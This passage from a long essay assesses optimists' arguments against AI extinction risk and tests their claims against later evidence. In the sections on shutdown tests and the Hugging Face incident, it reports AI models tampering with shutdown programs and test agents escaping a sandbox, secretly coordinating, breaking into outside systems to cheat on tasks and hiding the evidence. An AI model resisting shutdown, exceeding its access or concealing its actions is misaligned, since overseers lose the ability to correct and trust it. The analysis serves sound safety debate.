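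LeCun defended this view on Facebook in 2019, after posting a link to the Scientific American article he had written with Zador. A reader, Elliot Olds, objected that the article ignored instrumental convergence. He gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, and said it would resist being shut down. Several well-known researchers joined the discussion, and the post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces their comments.

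### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, replied with a toy example of a Markov decision process. This common mathematical model of choice over time lists the situations a machine can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the reward for arriving there. The optimal plan is the one with the highest expected reward.

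In Russell's example, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A nearby human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of being switched off is 1%, the robot gets 0.99 points on average if it ignores the human and 1 point if it presses the button first, so pressing it is optimal. Russell had given the robot no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, and he called the result "a simple mathematical observation".

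Zador questioned whether switching off the human is optimal. He argued that killing people is risky because others will retaliate or build robots to protect them. In the model, this adds a chance r that somebody stops the robot because it pressed the button. Pressing it is then worth 1 − r, which beats 0.99 only if r is below 1%. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem, like someone who denies that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Russell was right about his own model, in which pressing the button carries no penalty, but Zador was right that we can't tell from the model alone how often real machines will face such a choice.

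Zador also pointed out that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have endless other ways to protect itself, such as a force field around its off switch. Russell said that people want to avoid that too.

LeCun's solution was to add terms to the objective. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if the designers subtract half a point for harming the human.

| Robot's plan | Chance of delivering the coffee | Score with no penalty | Score with the penalty |
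|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the human alone | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Switch off the human first | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lock the human out first | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The penalty stops the robot from harming anyone, but the robot locks the door instead. The designers can add a penalty for that too, and LeCun expected them to. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such exceptions for anyone to write them all into an objective.

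### LeCun's five replies

When Bengio asked for his response to Russell, LeCun gave five numbered replies:

1. Once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
2. People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent and very powerful machine open-ended objectives without any safeguards.
3. They would have to be rather incompetent not to include a way of adding new terms later, when the machine behaved badly in some way they had not foreseen. Education and laws do this for humans.
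4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and its size and needs leave it open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine, designed only to neutralize the first, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

The first reply works for an errand but not for Olds's stock trader, whose task never ends. Even the coffee robot has a reason to resist until the coffee arrives. The fifth reply depends heavily on the word "always". A chess program may still beat a general model at chess, but stopping an intruder that can try anything is a much less specialized job.

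LeCun relied mainly on the replies about stupidity and incompetence. He compared Russell's worry to observing that cars without brakes would kill people, and asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. Mallah suggested that people have strong incentives to make money from AI before it is safe enough. Russell said developers were already building machines with the wrong objectives, such as social media systems that choose what to show people by maximizing clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had given an enormously powerful system an objective that was wrong and had to be replaced.

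Both of them could cite the Facebook case, because it shows that capable engineers sometimes choose a bad objective and that they can change it once they see the results. LeCun made similar points when he listed what he thought they agreed on. He said that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives, and must do so when bad effects appear. He expected mistakes, and recalled that early jetliners lost wings. He denied only that there was a high risk of building an existential threat by accident.

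Trying to sum up the dispute, Bengio guessed that LeCun and Zador would be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1% risk to everyone. He also worried that somebody would act stupidly or greedily even if good safeguards existed. At the time he distanced himself from Terminator scenarios, though he later changed his view of the danger.

### Pinker's version

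Pinker had made a similar argument a year earlier in his book *Enlightenment Now*, from which he adapted the Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*. Like LeCun and Zador, he separates intelligence from motivation and attributes people's desire to dominate to evolution. He writes that expecting a clever machine to seize power is like worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will swoop down and carry off cattle.

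Pinker then discusses the scenario in which a machine turns everything, including people, into paper clips. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they need two premises that he finds absurd. The first is that humans are brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The second is that the AI is brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what people meant. He argues that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and work out what a speaker intends, so engineers could not forget to add these abilities.

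Language models are evidence for Pinker's view that a machine can understand what people intend, as they were for Barnett's argument against the pessimists. But a machine can understand an intention without acting on it, so Pinker's reply applies only to disasters caused by misunderstanding.

Pinker also quotes Russell, who said that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is what building a bridge means. Pinker takes this to describe how people develop technology, working step by step, testing before use and constantly adjusting. In the Facebook exchange, Russell said that AI developers were not working to that standard and needed to change how they do AI.

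### Three claims and what would count against them

LeCun, Zador and Pinker ran together three claims that evidence can affect separately.

Russell could accept the claim about logic, that having a goal does not create a drive to survive, because his robot has no such drive. But LeCun also made a testable claim, that subgoals a machine adopts as a means to an end influence its behaviour much more weakly than built-in goals. As evidence he offered the orangutan, which lives alone and does not seek to dominate. His claim would be wrong if machines that nobody had trained to survive often blocked their own shutdown to finish a task, and it would be supported if machines regularly stopped halfway through a task when told to.

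The claim about conduct is that competent developers would not run powerful machines without proper safeguards. If a leading developer did so, that would be evidence against the claim. An optimist could answer that the machine was not powerful enough to count or that the developer was not competent, but an optimist who responds this way every time is no longer predicting anything about developers.

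The claim about correction is that people can stop a machine's misbehaviour by changing its objective. LeCun thought this would be "much, much easier" than changing human behaviour, because engineers can alter a machine's objective directly. It would count against him if developers discovered bad behaviour too late to prevent harm, or if it came back after they had tried to remove it.

If one of these claims fails, the others can still support the argument. If machines do resist shutdown, good developers may still prevent it, and if developers are careless, they may still be able to fix problems afterwards. The argument is in trouble only if all three claims fail, but each failure weakens it, as in the earlier example of the optimist with three barriers.

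### Tests of resistance to shutdown

The best-known tests of the claim about logic came from Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI models. In 2025 it gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it had.

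Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed that the models were trying to preserve themselves. The instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and a model might reasonably have put the problems first. When they stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models and found that some still tampered with the shutdown.

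If Rajamanoharan and Nanda are right, the models behaved much like the coffee robot. They had a task, the shutdown would have interrupted it, and they removed the obstacle. That counts against LeCun's idea that such subgoals are weak, at least in these models. But the remedy is close to the one he proposed, since adding one sentence about priorities changed what those models did. Somebody had to know that the sentence was needed, though, and Palisade's researchers had at first thought their instruction was clear.

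Palisade also found that models resisted more when the prompt stressed that they would never run again. An agent that only wanted to fetch coffee would have no reason to care about that. The models may have been imitating people. Language models never went through natural selection, as LeCun and Zador had stressed, but they learn from the writing of people who did, and could pick up self-protective behaviour that way. Neither side of the 2019 exchange discussed this possibility. The evidence for this explanation is thin, and the tests were artificial and the stakes trivial.

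### The agents that left their test environment

In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face reported a break-in, and five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) summarizes two investigations, one by OpenAI and one by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had been running internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, mainly on an unreleased research model. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's infrastructure. METR estimated that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. METR also warned that the records were vast and incomplete, and that it had needed other AI agents to help read them.

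Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* describes what the agents were trying to achieve. Between 30% and 40% of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents found a way to cheat. They assumed somebody would check how they had done it and broke into outside systems to learn about the checker and hide the evidence, but there was no checker. Some agents ended their own runs to get information that would help the rest, and a minority refused to take part because they considered it unethical.

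A drive to survive does not easily explain why some agents ended their own runs, so LeCun and Zador were right that a capable machine need not have one. That is not reassuring, because the other agents broke into a company's computers without such a drive. Social Europe argues that the agents were obedient and had no goals of their own, but Russell would say the same of the coffee robot.

Zador had compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638. He said this was a solution, but not a natural or likely one. Attacking another company to pass a test seems like such a solution, and METR estimated that more than half of the agents joined in. The agents shared a model and sent one another messages, so their behavior is closer to one odd choice than to 700 separate ones. Many of their tasks also had no legitimate solution, which makes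 odd solutions more likely. But developers had set those tasks without intending to provoke an attack.

LeCun has "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says they were "totally preventable" and the agents did exactly what people asked. He calls the sandboxes (sealed environments meant to contain the agents) "leaky and horribly designed", and adds that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) similarly blames handlers who encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. It cites Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who describes predictions of extinction as prophecies because they rest on untestable assumptions.

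Bengio called the same incident a wake-up call. The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'* reports his reaction alongside that of Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI in Sweden. She thinks calling the agents reckless excuses the company. In her view, deceptive behaviour in a test is evidence about the developer's precautions, not about a will emerging in the software. Her remedies are testing obligations, liability and enforceable conditions for release.

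Dignum may well be right that the developers are responsible, but that doesn't defend the 2019 argument, because LeCun had relied on developers to be competent. If a leading company let its agents out of a badly designed sandbox, it failed to build the safeguards he had counted on. The agents also hid what they did, which they would have had no reason to do if they had done only what people asked.

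Pinker's argument has a related problem. He expected developers to test a machine before they gave it power, and OpenAI was testing this one. To learn whether a model can break into computers, a developer has to let it try, and safety then depends on how well the test is contained. His article also mentions, as a reason for calm, that no program had yet "made a move toward taking over the lab". The agents of 2026 did not try to take over OpenAI, but they compromised some of its systems. Anyone who was reassured by the lack of such incidents in 2018 should be at least slightly worried by this one.

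The evidence on correction is mixed. Social Europe reports that OpenAI had cleaned its systems and wiped the agents' communication channels between an earlier training phase and the tests. Training had already reinforced the behaviour, so the agents rebuilt the channels. People discovered this after more than two months, largely by accident. Any guard machine of the kind LeCun described in his fifth reply was either missing or ineffective. But the harm was limited, and investigators could reconstruct much of what had happened. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked, still puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero.

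### Machines that are safe by construction

LeCun now bases his optimism about powerful AI on a different kind of machine. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, which the linguistics blog Language Log quotes in *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that are controllable and safe by design, and "not by fine-tuning". Developers use fine-tuning to make language models behave, by training a finished model further on examples of good conduct. LeCun and Manyika (2026) explain its main weakness in *Learning Abstractions*. People can ask an endless number of questions, but developers can train a model only on the common ones, so there is always a "long tail" of others on which it may produce nonsense. LeCun was talking about stupid answers, but the same gap in training would affect dangerous ones too.

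In a conversation that summer, which Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) records, he explained the alternative. An "objective-driven" system has a goal and a set of guardrails, and can do nothing except pursue the goal within the guardrails. It relies on a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the machine takes a given action. In simplified form, let a be a plan, f(a) the outcome that the world model predicts, C the distance between an outcome and the goal, and g a guardrail that is above zero whenever an outcome breaks a rule. The machine chooses the plan a that

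minimizes C(f(a)), subject to g(f(a)) ≤ 0.

This has two advantages over fine-tuning. The guardrail applies to every plan the machine considers, including plans for situations absent from its training, and engineers can tighten it without retraining the whole system. But the guarantee covers only what the machine predicts and what the guardrail measures. If f is wrong, a plan that looks safe may not be. If g leaves something out, the guardrail won't prevent it, just as nothing prevented the coffee robot from locking the door.

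Russell's example fits LeCun's design better than it fits a chatbot, because an objective-driven machine, like the coffee robot, would search for the best plan under a fixed objective. A very thorough search is also good at finding the few plans that a guardrail misjudges, as Soares replied to Barnett. Choosing objectives and guardrails so that the system does nothing dangerous looks a lot like value specification. LeCun conceded in 2025 that choosing them is "not a solved problem", though he considers it feasible.

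LeCun expects to have time to develop safeguards, because he thinks machines will reach the level of a rat or a cat before they approach that of a human. He said an AI system is about as likely to harm at least some people as the next jetliner you take is to blow up. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, objected that governments regulate aircraft very strictly and AI hardly at all. LeCun answered that AI systems for medicine and driving are carefully tested, and that chatbots aren't because they can do little harm.

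The jetliner figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is a risk per flight. If one flight in ten million ended in disaster, the same rate across a billion AI tasks a day would mean a hundred disasters a day, though most would presumably be small. People can also investigate a plane crash afterward, while pessimists fear an AI failure that would leave nobody able to do so.

### Whether LeCun has conceded anything

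LeCun used the safeguards argument in 2025 and again in October 2026, so he has not silently dropped it. He did not mention it in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, where he calls fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", but that interview was mostly about jobs and education, and the omission is weak evidence of a change in his argument.

LeCun's best defence starts with the 2019 exchange, in which he was already talking about safeguard terms in a machine's objective. He said there that autonomous systems would need an objective with a part that people could train, as he had pointed out in talks for several years. So he did not invent objective-driven AI to explain away what happened with language models. He also criticized fine-tuning well before July 2026, and the agents that broke out were built in the way he had criticized. He had allowed for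 accidents from the start, so the incidents would be AI's equivalent of early jetliners losing their wings. Finally, his remark about stupidity concerned people able to build a superintelligence, which nobody has done. On this reading, nothing he wrote in 2019 has turned out to be false.

This is a better record than the pessimists have for some of their restatements, because the earlier text does contain the later idea. But it doesn't save LeCun's claim about conduct, which was about how engineers behave in general and is why he compared AI to cars. If some of the best-funded laboratories in the world can't contain today's agents, people need a new reason to think they will contain stronger ones. LeCun's new reason is that the machines will be better designed. He may keep his conclusion, as Krabbe's skater did after giving up the almanac for the weather reports, but he can no longer use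 the competence of today's developers to support it.

A safer design also helps only if developers adopt it. They chose language models because these worked, while LeCun was publicly recommending something else. A company that earns billions from a less controllable product also has a reason to keep selling it. Mallah made roughly this point in 2019, and it has held up well. LeCun warns people not to trust chief executives who have an interest in what they sell. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is developing the alternative, so some of the same caution applies to him.

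His recent statements about language models are hard to reconcile. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026 that they are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. According to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said in Seoul the next month that developers can fine-tune these models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jets. So he doesn't quite hold that language models are uncontrollable. He seems to think that fine-tuning is good enough for weak machines and that strong ones will need a better method. That view is consistent, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face fall between weak and strong machines. They were doing much more than answering questions,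 and the incident raised no concerns for him.

LeCun could test his view without waiting for a superintelligence. Engineers could put an objective-driven agent and a fine-tuned language model of similar ability in the same imperfect sandbox and give them the same impossible tasks. His theory implies that the objective-driven agent would stay inside much more reliably, even in situations its makers had not foreseen. Researchers have already built a simple planner, V-JEPA 2, which they trained on over a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It planned how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects that were not in its training data. That result tests the world model but not the guardrails. Until somebody tests the guardrails, his proposal makes a definite prediction that has no evidence behind it.

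LeCun does admit to surprise on a technical matter. He told Manyika he had expected self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting missing parts of its data, to succeed first with video, and had not foreseen how well it would work for text. He seems to have made no similar admission about developers, and his confidence has not fallen. In July 2025 he argued for calm on the grounds that little harm had come from language models. If that was evidence for his view, the harm a year later was evidence against it and should have lowered his confidence a little.

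### Pinker's argument with Alexander

In September 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thinks such debates reward showmanship, but he stood by his claim that most doom scenarios, starting with the paper clip machine, are "preposterous". Two months later, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) cited his 2018 scepticism again and disputed Alexander's estimates of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will wipe out humanity. He has openly restated his position and kept its core, accepting that AI has real dangers and distinguishing ordinary AI safety from belief in doom.

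He chooses to attack the paper clip machine, the scenario where his old argument is strongest. The July agents expected disapproval and tried to avoid it; they did not misread an instruction in an absurdly literal way.

In the letter, Pinker first argues that pessimists wrongly treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of models has been better than the last at nearly everything. He cites a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores on any one benchmark. He also recalls that in 2022 and 2023 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome the simple failures of the time,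 which they then did.

LeCun and Pinker could be right about safeguards even if they are wrong about what intelligence is. A machine with uneven abilities can be dangerous if it is good at something like breaking into computers, and a machine that is better than people at everything can be safe if its makers control it. But Pinker's optimism in 2018 rested partly on his doubts about capability, since safeguards are unnecessary if the machine can't exist. As models improve, his optimism depends more on how developers behave.

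Pinker said in his letter that he shares Alexander's liking for bets, provided they concern verifiable predictions and not an audience's votes. The two could make such a bet on the claim about correction. They would agree on a period, perhaps two years, and bet on whether any leading developer will again report that its agents broke into outside systems in a way the developer had already tried to prevent.

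## Etzioni and Ng on AI being too distant to worry about

LeCun and Pinker expected developers to take care with dangerous machines. Around 2015 many optimists gave a simpler reason not to worry, that such machines were a very long way off. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni brought it to a wide audience. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

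### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng made his best-known remark in a late February 2015 interview, reproduced in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people may colonize Mars in a few hundred years, and overcrowding may then be a pressing problem, but nobody can do anything productive about it now. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but said he didn't know. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, heard him repeat the comparison at a conference in March 2016. He also used it at Stanford in 2017, according to Stanford's *Andrew Ng*, again giving a figure of hundreds or thousands of years.

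Ng conceded with this comparison that dangerous AI becomes a real problem once it is close, just as overcrowding would be a real problem for people who lived on Mars. The argument therefore supports putting the work off only if dangerous AI is still far away, and it gives no reason to think that the machines will be safe when they arrive.

Asked about the next 40 years, Ng said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He did offer some evidence that it was far off. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had read nearly every text available in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. People do still learn from far less text than programs need. But machine translation has since become very good anyway, so inefficient learning was a poor sign of how far off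 a skill was. Ng could fairly reply that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017 and was one of the new ideas he had said were needed.

Readers on LessWrong discussed the interview in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI is short for unfriendly AI). Several complained that "turning evil" was the wrong worry, since a program can do harm by following instructions that don't capture what its makers value. One said MIRI's position was that nobody knows when advanced AI will come, so nobody should be confident of having enough time. To answer that, Ng needed to be confident that advanced AI was far away, but he gave only a wide guess ("Maybe hundreds of years, maybe thousands, I don't know") and no probability that it would take just 30 years.

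### One question for 193 researchers

In March 2016 the AAAI, an American association of AI researchers, surveyed 193 of its Fellows on Etzioni's behalf. Fellows are chosen for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years. The survey had a single question, which asked when they thought we would achieve superintelligence. It used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people at almost everything, including original science and social skills. Eighty of the Fellows (41%) replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentages, and the numbers of people are calculated from them.

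| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, and the headline was that the experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that 25 years was beyond the foreseeable horizon, and therefore that 92.5% of the Fellows had placed superintelligence beyond it.

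Stuart Russell was one of the 54 who answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried about AI. He and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), pointing out that Etzioni had not asked the Fellows about threats. Bostrom thought the experts in his own surveys had given too little probability to late dates, and his book did not depend on superintelligence being close. Dafoe and Russell also asked whether we should ignore the risks of climate change because the worst are more than 25 years away. They noted that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75% of experts expected superintelligence to arrive.

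Their reply establishes that people's views on when advanced AI will arrive don't reveal how dangerous they think it will be, as Russell's own views showed. Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cited a survey by Bostrom in which more than half of the researchers who responded gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad on balance or extremely bad. Those outcomes range from mild disappointment to extinction, so the survey doesn't show how many researchers feared a catastrophe. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But this is only one example, and people also dismiss many technologies that never arrive.

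The Fellows' forecasts have not failed. By March 2026 only the period "in the next 10 years" had ended, which no Fellow had chosen, and no machine fitted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. The forecast of "more than 25 years" will fail if superintelligence arrives before 2041, and it can't be confirmed until then. Etzioni's inference from the Fellows' answers, however, failed within two months of publication.

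Etzioni responded to Dafoe and Russell on 2 November 2016. He apologized for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said he had also apologized to Bostrom by email. He said that his article had offered unique data, that he and his critics differed on many details, and that "time will tell". He didn't mention Russell's vote, and he neither defended nor withdrew his inference. The reply was short, and people often address the easiest point when space is tight.

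### Four canaries

In February 2020 Etzioni tried something more useful. He was tired of arguing about dates, and in a second article for MIT Technology Review he asked what would warn us that superintelligence was coming. He called the warnings canaries, after the birds that miners took underground because they collapsed before the air could kill a person. He named four:

- A program would formulate its own learning problems. Etzioni compared AI to a baby penguin, which its parents feed with fish they have caught and chewed. People choose the problem, collect and label the data, and leave the machine only the last step.
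- Cars would drive themselves at a human level, including in odd situations such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street.
- An AI doctor would interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues, and would come close to human doctors across a wide range of tasks and unexpected circumstances.
- A machine would pass a limited version of the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a computer from a human by conversing with it. Etzioni told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know. The sentence is based on a Winograd schema, a puzzle in which the reader has to work out what a word like "it" refers to. Etzioni said a substantive dialogue with Alexa on a rich topic would count.

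Etzioni excluded the full Turing test because a machine that passed it would already have reached human level, which is too late for a warning. He also excluded victories at games like Go, which he credited to the human programmers.

Etzioni endorsed Ng's comparison with Mars, writing that Ng was "entirely correct" until the canaries, Etzioni's warning signs of human-level AI, started dying. If one died, he wrote, there would be "ample time" before human-level AI to design robust off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross. Etzioni deserves credit for saying in advance what would count against his view, which few optimists had done. Readers can judge his view by those conditions without having to guess what he meant.

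### The canaries in 2026

One of Etzioni's canaries, the warning sign for dialogue, has now appeared. ChatGPT came out less than three years after the article, and by 2026 millions of people were having conversations on rich topics with machines that easily handle Winograd schemas like the one about the trophy and the suitcase. Progress had already begun when Etzioni wrote. A commenter under *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a paragraph-by-paragraph reply on LessWrong, noted that the 2019 model GPT-2 had raised the best language-model score on these schemas from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people.

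Someone could object that chatbots talk without understanding. Etzioni made a similar point in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (October 2020), where he denied that GPT-3 understood a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. But his canary was about what a machine could do in a conversation, and he had tested Alexa by asking it a question. Adding understanding as a condition now would be an ad hoc rescue unless he specified what a machine would have to say to show understanding.

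Self-driving cars are harder to judge. By 2025 Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities, and by its own count its cars injured fewer people per mile than human drivers. But they drove only in areas the company had chosen and prepared, and Etzioni asked for "human-level driving". He didn't say whether that meant driving as well as a person on some roads or on every road a person can use. Commenters under Aryeh Englander's *New article from Oren Etzioni* (2020) were disagreeing about this within days. One thought that cars could easily match a teenager who texts while driving, and predicted that people would raise the standard whenever a machine came near it. Another said that good results on easy roads meant little, because most of the benefit comes from taking the human out of the car. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars count for far more than driver-assistance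 systems.

The evidence on AI doctors is thinner. Ng's newsletter The Batch (2025) mentions in a summary of that year's research that a medical dialogue model had diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors working without AI. Etzioni had asked for a wide range of tasks, and this result covers the interview and part of the reasoning, but not examining patients, managing an illness for years or handling whatever problems patients bring in.

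People will probably argue longest about Etzioni's canary of machines formulating their own learning problems. In the Stanford conversation he said this meant that the program decides it wants to learn something, labels the data, and writes the loss function, the formula that measures its errors during training. By 2026 the AI systems that wrote code and helped with research at leading developers could handle the labelling and the formula, but people still chose what to work on. The canary is therefore close to collapse if it is about technical work, but may be fairly healthy if it is about a machine deciding for itself what is worth learning. Etzioni's example begins with a teenager who wants to drive to be independent of her parents, which suggests he meant the second. Ng also complained in November 2025 that there were few tools, all of them inefficient, for getting a model to learn a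 particular job from feedback and practice, as a new employee does. The LessWrong critic had agreed with Etzioni that this canary would probably survive the 2020s, so it isn't an example of only optimists underestimating the pace of progress.

Etzioni never said how many canaries had to die, but one seems to be enough, since he wrote of what would follow when "a canary" collapsed and said that Ng was right until they "start" dying. By Etzioni's own terms, then, the comparison with Mars stopped applying when machines learned to hold a conversation. In the Stanford interview, Etzioni said that this would mean AI was "a lot closer than we thought".

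### Was there ample time?

Etzioni needed the time between the first dead canary and human-level AI to be longer than the time it takes to prepare, but he estimated neither. He had also introduced canaries as signs that superintelligence was "around the corner", which is hard to reconcile with having ample time.

His critics attacked both numbers. The LessWrong reply, written as Covid was spreading, compared his advice to cutting the budget for pandemic preparation until an outbreak begins. A commenter on Englander's post imagined a student with an assignment due in March who decides to start when it snows. Snow does suggest that March is coming, but the student can't tell from it how long the assignment will take, and it doesn't help with the writing.

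Etzioni's second argument against early preparation was that planning for a very unlikely disaster because the stakes are enormous repeats Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Such reasoning can justify anything, since one can equally imagine a god who sends Christians to hell. This is a sound objection to multiplying a tiny probability by an infinite harm. The reply on LessWrong was that the probability of human-level AI arriving soon was not tiny, and that it was higher than the chance of a car crash on any given day, for which people still fasten their seatbelts. For his objection to apply, Etzioni first needed to show that AI was almost certainly distant.

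A better argument for waiting is that people who prepare for a machine nobody has designed may prepare for the wrong one. Pessimists spent years on the theory of machines that maximize a utility function, and language models turned out rather different. Englander thought that building self-driving cars and AI doctors would force engineers to solve smaller safety problems, though he left open whether the solutions would work on stronger systems. But another commenter on LessWrong argued that some safety research is useful only if it comes early. If one route to advanced AI leads to designs that people can control and another doesn't, it helps to know before the industry chooses a route.

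Almost four years after ChatGPT's release, developers had not finished either of the jobs that Etzioni thought they would have time for. Some models tampered with their shutdown program in Palisade's tests in 2025, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 got out of the environment meant to hold them. That doesn't refute him yet, because developers have until human-level AI arrives, which on Ng's estimate is decades away. Others expect it much sooner. In 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. An executive's announcement proves little about the date, but disagreement by decades among such people is a reason not to count on having decades left.

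### What Etzioni has said since

Etzioni had an early chance to revise his view when GPT-3 appeared a few months after the article. In the Stanford conversation, he placed it in a long line of disappointments and called it "déjà vu all over again". He recalled that when a program proved theorems in logic in the 1950s, people thought human-level intelligence was near. He said the canaries had not fallen, which was a fair reading at the time. He also compared GPT-3 to a Boeing 747, which flies without resembling a bird, and asked whether such systems might be another route to intelligence.

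In the same conversation, Etzioni said he would make a machine take the SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essay, before letting it try the conversational part of a Turing test. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 and 700 out of 800 on the exam's two main sections. Etzioni considered the SAT only the start of a proper Turing test, so GPT-4 hadn't passed the full test, but he had chosen the exam because he thought it would expose the technology's weaknesses.

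Etzioni's later view of the risk is unclear. In March 2026 he discussed AI agents at a GeekWire event about their business uses. If he didn't mention the canaries from his 2020 article there, that would be very weak evidence that he had changed his mind. No retraction of the article has come to light, nor any restatement since ChatGPT's release. Showing that he silently dropped the claim would require searching his interviews and articles since late 2022. His signature on a public warning about AI wouldn't settle the matter, since people can sign one without changing their minds about how soon the danger could arrive.

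### What Ng has said since

On 30 May 2023 Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Ng disagreed a week later in an open letter, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), writing that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He listed AI's benefits, cited critics who thought the warnings distracted people from present harms, and recalled earlier panics about novels and elevators. But out of respect for some of the signatories, he felt an ethical duty to keep an open mind, and he promised to consult people who took the risk seriously and report back.

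Ng did not mention Mars in that letter, or say that dangerous AI was hundreds of years away. By the standard for judging silence, this omission was evidence that he no longer thought dangerous AI was far off, because he was answering the same question as in 2015 and listing his reasons. But he still held that view. In November 2025 he told readers of The Batch that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can was "still decades away or longer". QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026), from the following March, repeats the view in its headline.

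Ng's timeline has shortened, though. In 2015 he spoke of hundreds or thousands of years before AI might turn evil, and in 2025 he spoke of decades or longer before AI matches people. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. But if "decades" means 30 years, the newer one points to 2055, exactly 40 years after the interview in which he answered a question about the next 40 years with his Mars comparison. He didn't tell his readers in 2025 that his timeline had shortened.

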